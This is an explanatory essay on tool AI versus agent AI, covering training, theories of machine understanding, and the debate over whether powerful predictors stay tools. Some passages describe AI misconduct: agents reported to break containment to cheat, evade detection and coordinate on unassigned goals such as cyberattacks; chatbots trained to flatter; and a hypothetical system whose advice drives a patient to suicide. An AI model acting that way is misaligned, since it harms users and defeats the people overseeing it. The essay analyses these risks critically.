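# Tool AI and General AI: What Predictive Systems Understand and When to Rely on Them

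## Narrow tools, general systems and the meanings of "understanding"

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that gives a person information or options and leaves the action to that person. A program that marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram is tool AI, because a radiologist decides what to do about the mark. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself, as a driverless taxi does when it changes lanes. AI systems also differ in breadth. A narrow system is built for one task or field, such as forecasting storms, while a general system, such as ChatGPT or one of its rivals, handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each.

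Many of these systems are predictors. They estimate the probability of a tumour, a storm track, a reoffence or the next word of a text, and some are very accurate. Whether such accuracy amounts to understanding matters to people who use predictions to make decisions. A judge who relies on a risk score assumes that whatever made the score accurate for past defendants also holds for the current one. That assumption would seem safer if the system had captured why people reoffend than if it had stored a pattern in old files.

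### Breadth and autonomy

Whether a system is a tool or an agent is a separate question from how general it is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates autonomy and generality on separate scales from 0 to 5. The autonomy scale runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or body it works for) dictates to one that works without any oversight. On the generality scale, level 1 is mastery of a single task, level 2 covers a family of related tasks, level 3 covers several domains that require different abilities, and level 5 covers the whole range of human cognitive work.

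They then rate four systems. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 and 2. ChatGPT-3.5, the plain chatbot of 2022, gets 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model with access to a browser and other software, gets 3 and 3. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and individual ones can be disputed. Still, the most autonomous system is fairly narrow and the least autonomous is general, which is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that more general systems are more autonomous.

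Some common kinds of system fall out as follows.

| System | Breadth | Tool or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine that suggests moves to someone studying a game | Narrow | Tool |
| The same engine playing its own games online | Narrow | Agent, though its actions reach no further than the board |
| Tumour detector | Narrow | Tool |
| Plain chatbot | General | Tool |
| Coding agent that writes, edits and runs programs | General | Agent |

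The chess engine appears twice because moving it from one row to the other only requires somebody to connect its output to the board, with no change inside the engine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw the same contrast in medicine, between an AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review and one that gives the treatment through connected devices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) extends the point to agents that run on language models. A developer can keep the model, its software and its surroundings fixed and still choose among five levels of autonomy, which differ in the role they leave to the user. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, list these roles as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Whether a system is a tool therefore depends largely on the arrangement between software and people, and only partly on the software itself.

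Whether a system acts on its own output or leaves that to a person affects how its mistakes cause harm. A chatbot often does harm when a user acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent, as Staufer and colleagues note, can do the harm directly. A person who reviews the output before acting on it has a chance to catch errors, which is much of the appeal of Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal to build powerful AI as tools rather than agents. But people may not catch them. If a radiologist approves every mark a tool makes without looking, the tool functions almost like an agent, even though its software is the same.

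The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces disparate uses of it back to the 1970s, and the leading companies still define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. (A "tool" in that sense is a program that the model can call, such as a web browser, and is unrelated to tool AI.) Staufer and colleagues, who compiled an inventory of 30 widely used products, set working criteria instead of choosing a definition. A product had to operate with little supervision, make at least three tool calls of its own in pursuit of a high-level goal, have write access to a computer, and adapt to new tasks. The last criterion suits an inventory of products with broad impact, but it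 makes generality a requirement for being an agent, so a driverless taxi would not qualify.

The term "general" is no clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, and the report counts it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many further tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. All of those tasks lie in one field, so AlphaFold 3 is narrow by the definition used here. Coding agents can be general despite their name, because a system that can write and run any program can also sort photographs or fill in a spreadsheet. Staufer and colleagues accordingly include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in their inventory of general-purpose products but leave out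 assistants that only help with code.

### Training a predictor

Training works in much the same way for a tumour detector and a chatbot, but the detector is simpler. Its developers collect thousands of scans and label each one "tumour" or "no tumour". They build a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. A scan enters the network as a grid of brightness values. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer outputs the estimated probability of a tumour.

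The weights are arbitrary at first, so the estimate is too. A loss function measures how far the estimate is from the label, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds the estimates become good, and the developers check them on scans that they kept out of training. No one specifies what a tumour looks like. The network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, including one unrelated to disease, such as a faint mark left by the scanner of a hospital that treats the sickest patients.

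A language model learns to predict text. In the account that Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give of the process, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

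The vertical bar means "given". After "To be or not to", a trained model puts most of the probability on "be". The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave "be" a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and a model that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. This training task, called next-token prediction, needs no human labels because every text already contains the right answers. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. To write something new, the system picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

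Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the network weigh the other tokens in the text by their relevance to the one it is processing. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention lets the network link "it" to "class" rather than "student".

During pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge body of text, often trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. It may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training makes the model usable by training it further on examples of good responses to requests. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The score can be based on which of several responses human raters preferred or, in areas such as mathematics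 and programming, on a computer's check of whether the answer is right.

Much recent progress has come from training models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system that didn't write out steps answered "a sugar cube", while one that did considered a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, compared each with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Developers then put the model inside a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. If developers add software that lets a model plan, keep notes and operate a computer, the same model can power an agent.

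The network's training objective does not settle whether it can reason or understand. This history leads some people to argue that, because developers trained the network to predict the next token, it only predicts tokens and so cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this argument the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which optimises the network for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system came to do. Natural selection, for example, favoured only reproduction, yet it produced humans, who can do algebra. These objections are sound, but they don't show that the network understands. For most purposes, one has to examine the trained system to find out.

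### Does system S understand target T?

Psychologists, philosophers and engineers use "understand" in different ways. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that makes the differences explicit. It puts questions about understanding in a fixed form: does system S understand target T?

Both letters need to be specified. "Does ChatGPT understand logic?" could be about transformer networks as a class, one trained model with its weights frozen, that model with access to a web browser or a person's hints, or the person and the model as a unit. T needs the same care, because a system might understand English grammar without understanding the meanings of English words. The choice of T matters particularly for narrow systems. The claim that a tumour detector understands cancer is much stronger than the claim that it understands which textures on a scan are associated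 with malignancy, and evidence for the second claim may not be evidence for the first.

Chen and colleagues sort existing views of understanding into two families. On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal representation of it. Researchers who take this view of AI often look for a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of some part of the world and that the system uses in producing its outputs. On an ability-based account, understanding means being able to do the right things, including in new cases, and it does not matter what goes on inside. Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use belongs to the ability-based family, and so does a version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both.

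An internal representation of a law seems not to be enough for understanding if it doesn't guide how someone applies the law. If a person's brain demonstrably encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the person constantly misapplied it, few people would say that they understood it. Accounts that treat understanding as an ability face a different problem, because nobody can observe an ability directly. Researchers observe a finite number of performances and must decide how general an ability those performances reveal.

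Either account can include further requirements. One concerns causal history, or etiology. On this view, an image classifier's label "class 949" refers to strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. The other concerns conscious experience, or phenomenology. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a girl of 13 whose mother says the girl has no idea what love is. The mother's point is that her daughter has never felt love, and she is not accusing her of misusing the word. Chen and colleagues do not endorse any one of these options, and they allow that different purposes may call for different notions of understanding.

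### A look-up table and an equation

They test the options on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observed distances for one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws as d = ½ × g × t², where t is the time in seconds and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula gives 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 metres for three. Real objects fall slightly less far because air slows them down, an effect that is included in the observations but not in the formula. LOOK-UP can therefore be more accurate for times in its table. In the example, the invented test scores are 83% for LOOK-UP and 76% for EQUATION.

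Two fictional scientists accept all these facts. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply, because it scored higher, while Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because of what it has inside.

A model-based account of understanding favours Dr Decode. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, which implies that doubling the time quadruples the distance, while LOOK-UP contains only the pairs of numbers from which somebody else might work that out.

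An ability-based account could rank either program higher, depending on which abilities count. If the only relevant ability is doing well on this particular test, LOOK-UP ranks higher. But most people who favour such accounts want performance on new cases to count. LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds, so it gives no answer for the distance after 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. LOOK-UP would score zero on a test made up entirely of times between whole seconds, so its seven-point lead depended on the choice of questions as much as on the program.

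The two accounts can still disagree. Suppose the makers of LOOK-UP kept dropping things until the table had an entry for every hundredth of a second. Ordinary questions about falls on Earth would no longer distinguish it from EQUATION. On a model-based account, nothing important has changed, since the table is only longer. A defender of the ability-based account must either grant that the enlarged LOOK-UP understands or name some further ability that it lacks. One such ability is predicting falls on the Moon, where there is no air to affect the result. EQUATION can do this if g is changed to 1.6, while LOOK-UP would need a new set of observations. Several philosophers do tie understanding to questions of the form "what if things had been different?" A drawback of this reply is that the verdict then depends on which what-if questions one thinks to ask.

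The additional requirements complicate the ranking. If the table's entries are real measurements, LOOK-UP has a direct causal link to falling objects, including the effects of air resistance. That might support crediting it with some understanding of those falls, though hardly of gravity. The example does not specify EQUATION's history. Requiring conscious experience does not distinguish the two programs.

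The two scientists disagree about how the score of 83 relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, and to that extent no later discovery about the inside of the program could overturn it. Dr Decode thinks the score is only evidence of understanding, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection, so better evidence can override it. Chen and colleagues observe that in practice researchers mostly treat scores as Dr Decode does, whatever their official view. Someone who gives a model a few hundred puzzles wants to learn about its reasoning in general, not just about those puzzles.

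Inferring an ability from a test score requires an argument connecting the two, and arguments that work for people may fail for machines. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. An examiner can infer a good deal from a person's score about how they will handle an unfamiliar case, because of what people generally have to learn to pass. Nobody had established the same connection for a language model. Its training text might have contained the test questions or similar ones, or it might have exploited superficial patterns in how examiners write. Low scores can also mislead because, as Millière and Buckner point out, a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question, much as a good chess player may lose in a noisy room.

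### Kinds of evidence

Several lines of research bear on what predictors understand and on when people should rely on them.

- Philosophical argument can clarify what would count as understanding. Some arguments aim to settle the matter before anyone runs a test, and John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, is the best known.
- Mathematics can prove what a sufficiently good predictor must have captured about the source of its data, or what a given kind of network cannot compute. Such proofs are as strong as their assumptions, which real systems may not satisfy.
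- Experiments in small artificial worlds, such as a board game, let researchers compare what a network has learned with rules that they know completely. The open question is how far the findings carry over to language or medicine.
- Tests on unusual or altered cases bear directly on ability-based understanding. They help to distinguish a system that copes with new situations from one that does well only near its training examples.
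- Studies of the inside of a model bear most directly on model-based understanding. Showing that a network's internal activity contains some piece of information is only a start, since the network may make no use of it. Interventions go further. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a language model's activity, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.
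- The record of predictive tools in hospitals, courts and public offices can reveal whether accuracy survived the move out of the laboratory. It often leaves open why a tool failed.
- Trials of people deciding with a tool's advice measure the person and the tool together. They can show that an accurate tool leaves decisions no better, or that a mediocre one improves them, which no test of the software alone could do.

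## The argument over whether powerful AI can stay a tool

If a chess engine becomes an agent once its output is connected to the board, a far more powerful system might not stay a tool for long. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought such a system could remain a tool. In 2011 and 2012 he was assessing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The institute's researchers hoped to make AGI safe by giving it the right goals, and Karnofsky complained that they had hardly considered AGI without goals.

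### Displaying a plan instead of carrying it out

In a 2012 critique, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool. He wrote that the program considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky generalised this into a contrast between a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The tool then displays A to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent executes A.

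The tool's instructions don't direct it to bring about an outcome in the world, so Karnofsky expected it to make mistakes but not to trick people. This made it different from the "oracle AI" that the institute's researchers had discussed, a system with its own goals that people confine and question. He added that programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software, and concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

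Karnofsky also answered objections. Some people had told him that AGI would come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others said that a tool would need to act to gather data, but he thought it could take its data as given and recommend collecting more. He did not deny that somebody might build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals, but he thought anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so he saw security as the remedy.

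The emails published with Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011) describe an even simpler version, a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought this arrangement was unstable because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor for the action that would best serve some goal, then carried it out. He gave the example of a master program that used the predictor to choose which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but he thought that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Driverless taxis have since made that a poor example.

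### Plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He first argued that tools would not make the institute's work redundant. A system that recommends plans and one that executes them both need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and some grasp of what the user wants. Building either one safely would take much the same expertise.

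Yudkowsky also objected to the design Karnofsky had sketched, a program that would go through all possible actions, predict and score the outcome of each, and report the one with the highest score. He argued that no program can examine all possible actions, and that even Google Maps does not check every route. A practical program has to search selectively, so on a hard problem its answer depends on the search method as well as the user's goal.

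It is also hard to report the winning plan in a form the user can check. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user may be unable to verify even that the protein will fold as predicted. People would then be taking the plan on faith, and their approval would add little safety. This problem is serious, and it is worse for plans that can't be tested first, such as a military campaign. A laboratory can at least make the protein and test it on cells without following the reasoning behind it.

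Even a program instructed to prefer plans that people can understand can go wrong in other ways if it chooses its explanations by their effects on people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide. The answer scores perfectly because it led to the disease being eliminated at no cost.

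K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a partial solution in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A program can rank options by the results of carrying them out, without ranking its messages by how people react to them. The hopeless forecast would then get no score, because it isn't a treatment. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

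Yudkowsky next argued that the institute had not been negligent in passing over tool AI, because the idea was not that obvious. Pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not settled on it either. He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. A computer reallocates memory without the user's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's. People think software waits for their approval because they see only the parts that do.

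Finally, he argued that specialists should judge such designs, and that they would have to work out exactly what people gain by routing plans through a human. He admitted that he had made little progress on this himself.

### Speed and learning

The first of two arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, is that developers will stop asking a person for advice if the delay outweighs the benefit. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. Suppose a human check takes half the time a firm needs to make a trade. Even infinitely fast software could then only double the firm's speed. In general, if the human step takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. As the software gets faster, the person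 accounts for more of the remaining delay, and the reward for removing the person grows.

Quality can push in the same direction. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

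Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to learn from learns faster. Suppose a machine part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to within a degree. Testing random temperatures would take roughly a thousand trials. Starting at 500, moving to 250 or 750 depending on the result and then continuing to halve the interval would take about ten. Some skills are almost impossible to learn from data that nobody has chosen. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system could not learn to grip from it. A robot can make progress if it tries a movement, sees how close it came to gripping, and adjusts.

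Gwern applies the same reasoning inside the computer. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to work on a problem, and a training program can select the most informative examples. Gwern counts all of these as actions, but this part of the argument proves less than it seems to. A system that picks its own training examples and spends longer on hard questions is still a tool if it leaves every action in the outside world to a person. The engineer's thermometer and the robot's gripper, by contrast, require somebody or something to intervene in the world.

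Gwern also argues that an agent should never perform worse than a tool because it can always refrain from acting, and calls this a trivial proof. As Gwern acknowledges, this holds only if the agent has learned when to refrain. The argument concerns performance rather than safety.

### Many bounded services

In his report, Drexler questions whether anyone needs a general agent. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, starts from what AI systems do for people. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document is an example. An AGI agent would instead pursue open-ended goals for an unlimited period.

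In this scheme, generality comes from many services, including some that develop new ones. If a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan, some services prepare the data, others train and test a model, and people set the aim and decide whether to use the result. AI can speed up AI research in this way without any program rewriting itself. Agents may be one kind of product among others. Drexler even claims that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services can provide.

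The main objection concerns how developers would build the services. *Reframing Superintelligence* came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early language model. More than four years later, the forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticized the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The post's author had understood from the report that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Drexler's own review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, argues that the abstract model fits reality quite well, even though language models turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.

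Both assessments can be right. A company can offer translation and bookkeeping as separate, bounded services while running both on the same general model. Only the product is then limited, so another developer can use the same model to build an open-ended agent.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to build the limits into the model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would help scientists with research, help develop smarter AI safely, and act as a guardrail on other companies' agents.

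Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in three stages.

1. **Ingest.** Software turns documents into statements that record who said what. A brochure's sentence "this drug works" becomes "the company claimed that this drug works". Only such things as direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts.
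2. **Predict.** Developers train a network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement y is true, given a context x and the data. "This drug works" is one of those statements, because its truth or falsity helps to explain what the company, the trial doctors and the patients reported. An ordinary language model estimates what people would write about the drug, while the Predictor is supposed to estimate whether it works. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much like steps in an argument, and the Predictor assesses each one.
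3. **Deploy.** Ordinary, inspectable code decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how much more likely some specified harm would be if the system answered than if it stayed silent, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The same check can govern an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and separate software compares them with safety limits before it permits the installation.

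During training, developers must never adjust or select the Predictor according to the effects its answers have in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Chatbots don't meet this condition, because post-training rewards answers that human raters like, and flattery can please them. The Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, so nothing in training should favour answers that steer people.

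A network might still turn out dangerous by accident. The 2026 paper bounds that risk with an inequality:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups possible Predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards harm. They prove the inequality under stated conditions, but nobody has measured R or C in a working system. They also don't provide a finished method for the ingest stage, which has to separate claims from facts across an enormous body of text.

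*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critique of the 2025 paper, also argues that observation alone often cannot separate cause from correlation, so a system that never acts would learn less about the world and fall behind rivals that explore. This overstates the limits on what such a system could know, since the records of other people's experiments include interventions, and the system can learn about causes from them. The argument is stronger when applied to speed, because somebody else must run the next experiment and add the result to the data for a later round of training.

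The other difficulty is that a truthful answer to "how can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee explicitly excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. Tallinn's "master" program is such an agent. The design therefore addresses the fear that a predictor might develop its own goals, but not what people will connect it to. It also remains unfinished. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) described Bengio's team as still building it.

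### Three properties and the case for specialists

In the 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, defines full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. He proposes laws to prevent that combination, partly by capping the computing power developers may use, while leaving most other AI available as tools.

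The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and need more careful management. Aguirre uses "tool" to cover more than software that leaves the action to a person. The term includes the bidding bot, which acts by itself, because people can control it.

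But the three properties are not independent, as Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote. Greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. For example, his table of systems from early 2025 lists o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as a possible case of partial AGI once developers have equipped it with tools and supporting software. A regulator who approved the model without these additions would have approved most of the more dangerous system.

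If specialised systems are better anyway, there may be less reason to approach that combination at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author. The paper argues that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. With limited computing power, a system that does both will probably do each less well than a specialist, because the tasks compete for the same weights and training on one can damage performance on the other. The paper's leading example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on protein structure.

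Goldfeder and colleagues extend the argument to people. They say Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other humans are so bad at it, and ordinary computers now play far better. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They would judge AI by how quickly it learns new and useful tasks.

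Much of the case depends on what counts as one system. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could match a specialist if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself, and many large models already do something similar. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the problems people care about have a lot in common, so a model can gain from learning them together. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves credit the training method behind general language models with the best results in most domains.

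Even if specialists did win, they would not have to be tools. A laundry-folding robot is a specialist and an agent.

### What developers built

Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky foresaw how general systems would arrive. In 2011, Karnofsky doubted that trial and error could produce AGI, because that approach seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. He expected people would first need to understand general intelligence well enough to write it down. Tallinn thought it more likely that early versions of a program would help build later ones. Developers trained networks to predict text, and the networks became general without anyone having formalised intelligence and before they could do much on their own.

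For several years, Karnofsky seemed to have been right. ChatGPT answered questions and left people to act on the answers. It also usually understood what they meant, an ability Yudkowsky had listed among the parts of Karnofsky's design that nobody knew how to build. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in chatbots but thought Gwern's prediction was ultimately proving more accurate, because companies were turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could.

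These tools differed from the kind Karnofsky had described, however. His example, Google Maps, scores routes and shows the scores. A text predictor learns to continue what people wrote, including people who were scheming or lying. Gwern remarks on how well GPT-3, a 2020 model, could imitate agents. Post-training on human ratings then rewards answers for their effect on a reader. Karnofsky expected that a tool would not trick its users because it would have no built-in incentive to do so. A chatbot trained this way can have that incentive even if it leaves every action to its user.

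Turning chatbots into agents took further training, a software loop and access to tools. The loop gives the model a goal and a record of events so far. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The software executes it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task is done or a limit is reached. This loop is almost exactly Tallinn's "master" program. Reinforcement learning on long tasks then makes the model better at choosing the next command.

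By 2026 such systems were doing much more than filling in forms. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes "AI scientists" that generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. An earlier system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a 2025 workshop, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*. Some agents have also done harm. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) refers to recent incidents in which agents broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

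These events support Gwern's claim about the direction of commercial pressure and Tallinn's claim about how little it takes to convert a predictor. They do not refute Karnofsky's claim that a powerful tool is possible, since many people still use the same models as tools. They also do not establish Gwern's stronger claim that tools will be inferior in general. Reasoning about program structure can show that a design is possible or that a safeguard is easy to remove, but measurement is needed to find out how much people lose by keeping a human step, which varies by field.

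Under Amdahl's law, the time saved by removing human review depends on how much of the total time the review takes. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution quickly and easily, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Asking a person to approve every candidate in a mathematical search would bring it nearly to a halt. But if an experiment on cells takes three weeks and a scientist spends an hour deciding whether to run it, removing the scientist saves only about 0.2% of the time. Avoiding one bad experiment would save as much time as about 500 such reviews take.

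## Philosophical arguments about whether predicting words can be understanding

A scientist might be more willing to run an experiment without reviewing it if the system that proposed it understood biology. Some philosophers and linguists argue that a language model cannot understand anything, because of the kind of thing it is or the way it learned. Others think that nothing could predict text as well as language models do without understanding it.

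### The man in the Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), responded to some researchers' claim that programs that answered questions about short stories literally understood them. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written such a program and given it general information about restaurants. Given a story about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although that is not stated in the story.

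Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses the rulebook, which identifies symbols only by their shapes, to choose which Chinese symbols to send back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's.

1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
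2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.

Searle concludes that running a program, even the right one, is not enough for understanding. His argument applies to ChatGPT as much as to Schank's program, since a person with enough time could do a transformer's arithmetic by hand. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards people as machines that do. He also allows that other materials might have the same causal powers as brains, much as a different chemistry might support photosynthesis.

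According to the "systems reply", the man is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer assumes that a process in someone's head cannot understand anything that the person does not. Suppose Searle memorised a chess program rewritten as arithmetic on long numbers, without being told it was chess. The numbers he sent out could beat strong players. The process would take account of threats to the king, though Searle would not know there was a king. His ignorance would therefore be a poor guide to what the process was doing, and the same may be true of the Chinese program. This doesn't show that the system understands Chinese,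 and Searle is right that people who merely insist it does are assuming what they need to prove. But his argument works only if the system lacks understanding, and the man's ignorance does not establish that.

In the "robot reply", the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs, which connect its symbols to things. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. Here too he concludes that the whole system doesn't understand because the man inside it doesn't. He also points out that anyone who needs the camera to argue for understanding has given up the claim he set out to refute, that the program alone is enough.

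Searle applies the same reasoning to a program that simulates every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker. He replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, and concludes that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Because the argument applies equally to a simulated brain and a crude story program, it cannot help anyone choose between two AI systems. It also cannot be used to predict mistakes, since Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

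### A machine that looks up every answer

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that behaving intelligently is not enough for being intelligent. Block imagines a machine like LOOK-UP, but with a table of conversations instead of falling distances. Programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour and that has one side whose remarks all make sense. To give the machine a consistent character, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new sentence from the user, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything said so far, until the hour is up.

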